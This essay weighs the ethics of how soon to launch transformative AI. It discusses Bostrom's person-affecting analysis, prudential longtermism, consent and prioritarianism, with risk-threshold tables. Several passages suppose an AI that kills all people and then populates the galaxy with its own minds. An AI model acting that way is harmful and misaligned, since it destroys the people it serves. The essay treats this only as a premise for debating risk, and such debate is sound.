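About 62 million people now die each year. Suppose that AI is ready to launch with a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that a successful launch would save everyone then alive. If the world waits a year, 62 million people die, of whom an immediate launch would have saved about 50 million on average. But each percentage point by which the delay lowers the risk saves 82 million people on average. Among people now alive, waiting a year therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

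For the 80-year-old's own sake, the year would have to lower the risk by about 4 points. For humanity's survival, with a background danger of 0.1 per cent a year, 0.08 points would be enough. These thresholds divide the cases as follows:

| How much a year's delay lowers the risk | Best for an 80-year-old | Best for people now alive | Best for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.08 points | Launch | Launch | Launch |
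| 0.08 to 0.6 points | Launch | Launch | Wait |
| 0.6 to 4 points | Launch | Wait | Wait |
| More than 4 points | Wait | Wait | Wait |

In the second row, a healthy 30-year-old who campaigns for speed is giving up a little of their own safety for older people, which may be wrong but isn't selfish. In the third row, speed benefits mainly the old and the dying, at the expense of most other people alive. Someone who defends speed as altruistic therefore has to believe that delay would reduce the risk very little. If the risk is 20 per cent, a fall of 0.6 percentage points removes only about 3 per cent of it.

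One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people, including its supporters' own parents, by delaying medical progress. A pause could be compared to stopping a surgeon at gunpoint while a patient dies, but the other patients would be entitled to do that if the operation had a one-in-five chance of blowing up the hospital. Still, supporters of a pause should admit that more people will probably die because of it if AI would have worked.

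People who hold the person-affecting view can explain why they leave out future people by noting that our actions affect which people will exist. A large change to the world alters who meets whom and when they conceive, so different sperm fertilise different eggs and different people are born. Bostrom noted in 2003 that our actions can therefore hardly make any particular future person better or worse off. Somebody born in 2150 after a safe delay could not complain about the delay, because without it they would never have existed.

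By the same reasoning, if we left the next century so polluted that everyone born in it had a short but bearable life, none of them could complain. Yet most people would think we had done something badly wrong, which is a strong reason not to rely on the person-affecting view alone.

Even on the person-affecting view, extinction can be far worse than the loss of some ordinary decades. Bostrom argues that if nobody now alive could live to enjoy the distant future, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each person. Preventing it would then be very important, on the scale of ending world poverty or disease, but would not outrank everything else. But if some people now alive could live for an extremely long time, he argues, they have an enormous stake in humanity's survival. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below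 about 1 per cent. People who accept this have to balance speed against safety, because they benefit from a safe future only if they live to see it.

Gustafsson and Kosonen's *Prudential Longtermism* develops the second case. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the value of the world lie mainly in the far future. The usual argument for it relies on the huge number of people who might be born. Gustafsson and Kosonen rely instead on the later centuries that someone alive today might live through. Prudential longtermism is true of a person if our actions affect that person's expected well-being mainly through what happens to them in the far future, which begins a hundred years from now.

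They calculate how likely a cure for ageing would have to be. They assume that a cured person has a 0.13 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives an average of about 770 more years, 93.7 of them within the next century. Without the cure, the person lives another 50 years. If *q* is the chance that the cure works for this person, the expected years after the first century outnumber those within it when

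(770 − 93.7) × *q* > 93.7 × *q* + 50 × (1 − *q*),

which happens once *q* is above about 8 per cent. Anyone who gives themselves a better chance than that should expect more years of life after the next hundred than during them.

This is the weak version of Gustafsson and Kosonen's claim. In the strong version, the far future matters overwhelmingly more, which they take to mean at least 10,000 times as many expected years. A cure for ageing falls well short of that, because accidents would still kill people. Even a guaranteed cure would meet the threshold only if the yearly risk of death were about one in a million. They also consider copying minds into computers, where the copies could in principle run for much longer. But whether you should care about such a copy depends on what matters in survival. If what matters is Parfit's psychological connectedness, your connectedness to the copy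 will probably fade as it changes. If an unbroken chain of connections is enough, you could have a stake in the copy for as long as it runs.

It makes sense to put off planning your pension for those distant centuries until a cure exists, but not to put off dealing with the risk of extinction, because a catastrophe next year would take away both the centuries and the chance to plan for them. Prudential longtermism therefore gives selfish people a strong reason to care about the safety of AI, and about lock-in long after it arrives. It gives an 80-year-old much less reason to be patient, because she will see few of those centuries if she dies while waiting.

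### Would AI successors count?

Some advocates of faster AI also deny that the impartial view supports delay. They argue that an asteroid that killed everyone might leave Earth with no civilisation, whereas AIs that killed everyone might go on to fill the galaxy with minds of their own. If those minds could be happy, the future could still be good by the standards of a utilitarian who counts all happiness equally. They conclude that calling human extinction by AI an astronomical loss relies on a preference for one's own species, which is not a utilitarian assumption.

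The argument does expose a missing premise. *Astronomical Waste* is about the loss of intelligent life that began on Earth, so someone who applies it to AI must add that a future run by AIs would be much worse than one run by people. They could argue that AIs may not be conscious or may not value anything worth having. The reply is that nobody has shown either, and that AIs might be happier and kinder than we are.

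Even if we don't know how good either future would be, an impartial utilitarian still has good reason to delay a risky launch, though a weaker one than if AI would leave nothing behind. An AI that had killed eight billion people would have shown little concern for the welfare of others, which is some evidence about how it would treat the minds it created. Delay also leaves time to find out whether AIs are conscious, and humanity could still hand over the future later, but it could not reverse its own extinction.

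Even if AI successors were as valuable as people, the deaths of everyone now alive would be a catastrophe for the people who died. This argument is therefore no comfort to someone who hopes for AI because they want to live.

### What earlier generations would have gambled

Oliver Habryka's main objection to the person-affecting view is that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything on very faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

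A series of gambles can be disastrous even if each one is reasonable for the people who take it. Under the break-even formula, someone with 40 years left should accept a 3 per cent risk of death for a one-in-a-thousand chance of living another 1,400. Suppose that each of the roughly 40 generations of the past thousand years had taken a 3 per cent risk of human extinction for that chance, stopping only if one succeeded. There would be about a 70 per cent chance that humanity was now extinct, and about a 2 per cent chance that any generation had gained the extra years.

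A defender could answer that the present generation is special because its chance of a cure is far better than one in a thousand. That may be true, and it makes the gamble less foolish for people now alive, but it doesn't answer the objection that the view gives no weight to what each generation passes on. If our ancestors were obliged to leave us a world, it is hard to see why we owe our successors nothing.

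Bostrom mostly defends working out what the person-affecting view implies, rather than the view itself. He compares the view to one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where each moral theory you find plausible sends delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be right, and the delegates bargain. To know how the delegates would vote, you need to know what each of them wants.

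That is a good defence of studying the view, since philosophers often follow one assumption to see where it leads. Habryka replied that the paper doesn't limit itself to this. It calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for building superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. Häggström calls the passage that limits the paper's scope a deniability clause, and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first when the impartial one may never follow. Both complaints are fair, since a hurried reader will remember the surgery analogy, and Bostrom himself conceded that people may well quote the paper loosely.

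Giving even a little weight to future people would make a large difference to the launch date. The commenter who rebuilt the timing model supposed that everyone would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. Every launch date in Bostrom's main table then became at least four years later, and many became 10 to 20 years later. In the case mentioned earlier, where the wait lengthens from 8 months to 11 years, humanity's chance of survival rises from about 81 to 93 per cent if the background danger is 0.1 per cent a year.

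The commenter also tried a sacrifice of half. This delayed every launch by at least 28 years, but people who faced a starting risk of 20 per cent or less could still expect more than 550 years of life. The method is crude, and the sacrifice is pointless if waiting makes AI no safer. But it shows that the present generation could make AI safer for later ones and still expect very long lives, if its own prospects are as good as Bostrom assumes. Someone who expects a cure to add only 20 years could give up far less.

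### Who has to agree

Häggström thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without informed consent from the people it endangers. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, since somebody will always refuse, so he settles for a solid majority of the world's population. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

Bostrom's reply to Kulveit, that one can set out the tradeoffs regardless of who should decide, would apply here too. He added that the people who decide will probably not have the best claim to do so, and that others need to know which way to push them. This is true, but consent also affects whether the decision is right. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs them even if the operation succeeds.

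A majority vote to launch would not remove the problem entirely, because the majority would still impose a risk of death on everyone who voted no. A vote to wait would also have victims, because some of the old and sick would die who might have lived. Most of us think that people killed by a failed launch would have a stronger complaint than people who died of old age during a delay, because the first group would die from what somebody else did and the second from something that was going to kill them anyway. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter would disagree.

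A vote on when to launch transformative AI might turn out well for humanity even if everyone voted selfishly. The median person alive is a little over 30. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, more than half of the world's people would do best to wait well over a decade, and their children even longer. Old people would be outvoted. A launch by a few elderly billionaires or politicians would be much more dangerous than such a vote.

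Polls suggest that a majority would currently refuse, at least in the United States. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only about 5 per cent wanted development to continue as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's people, so we can't infer from this what the world would decide. But the wording alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

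We can't tell from these answers what people would say if they were confident of a cure. Some might change their minds, particularly if they were ill, and others might become more opposed. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper pointed out that many people, religious or not, find biological immortality repellent, and that the prospect of such a society may trouble them almost as much as the end of humanity. A calculation that credits these people with 1,400 good years counts as a benefit something they would vote against.

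### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

One moral argument for haste doesn't treat everyone's extra years alike. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer one for their own sake.

He distinguishes this from the fact that people benefit less from each extra year the more years they have. Giving $100 to a poor person may do more good than giving it to a rich person. But suppose the rich person is out of cash and needs a taxi home, so that both would benefit equally. A prioritarian would still give the money to the poor person, because their life is going worse overall.

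It is less obvious who counts as worse off when the benefit is life itself. An 80-year-old has fewer years left than a child but has already lived many more. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that extends their lives to 50, and there is only one dose. If years already lived counted against people, the 10-year-old would have the stronger claim, which he finds implausible because both would otherwise die at the same age.

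He prefers to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, children can expect longer lives than today's old people, because they will benefit from decades of medical progress. Centenarians have already had very long lives. People now around 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans, so this measure also gives extra weight to the old. In poor countries the pattern is less clear, because many infants die.

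Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have less time to wait, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in the average years people have left is smaller, but it doesn't close.

How much priority changes the best date depends on how fast AI is becoming safer. Imagine a world in which one person in 20 is 80 years old and everyone else is 30, with an AI ready to launch at a 20 per cent risk:

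| How much a year's delay reduces the risk | Each 30-year-old gains | Each 80-year-old loses | Weight on the old needed to favour launching now |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a tenth | 28 years | 28 years | 19 times |
| By a hundredth | 3 years | 52 years | hardly more than 1 |

In the first row, launching now would be right only if a year for an old person counted 19 times as much as a year for a young one. Few prioritarians would give the old that much priority. In the second row, the gains and losses almost cancel out, so even slight priority for the old is enough to make launching now right.

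A failed launch would also leave some people worse off than any 80-year-old. A child who dies at six because an AI killed everyone has had one of the shortest lives of all. If we give priority to whoever ends up with the least life, rather than whoever has the worst prospects beforehand, we should worry most about those children, which is a reason to wait.

Whether the poor would benefit from AI depends largely on whether they would get the treatment. A failed launch would kill them along with everyone else, but a successful one might bring the treatment to rich countries decades before poor ones. If it took 30 years to reach a poor country, a 50-year-old there would face the full risk now and probably die before the treatment arrived. Anyone who wants AI sooner for the sake of the poor should care at least as much about how quickly the treatment would spread as about the launch date.
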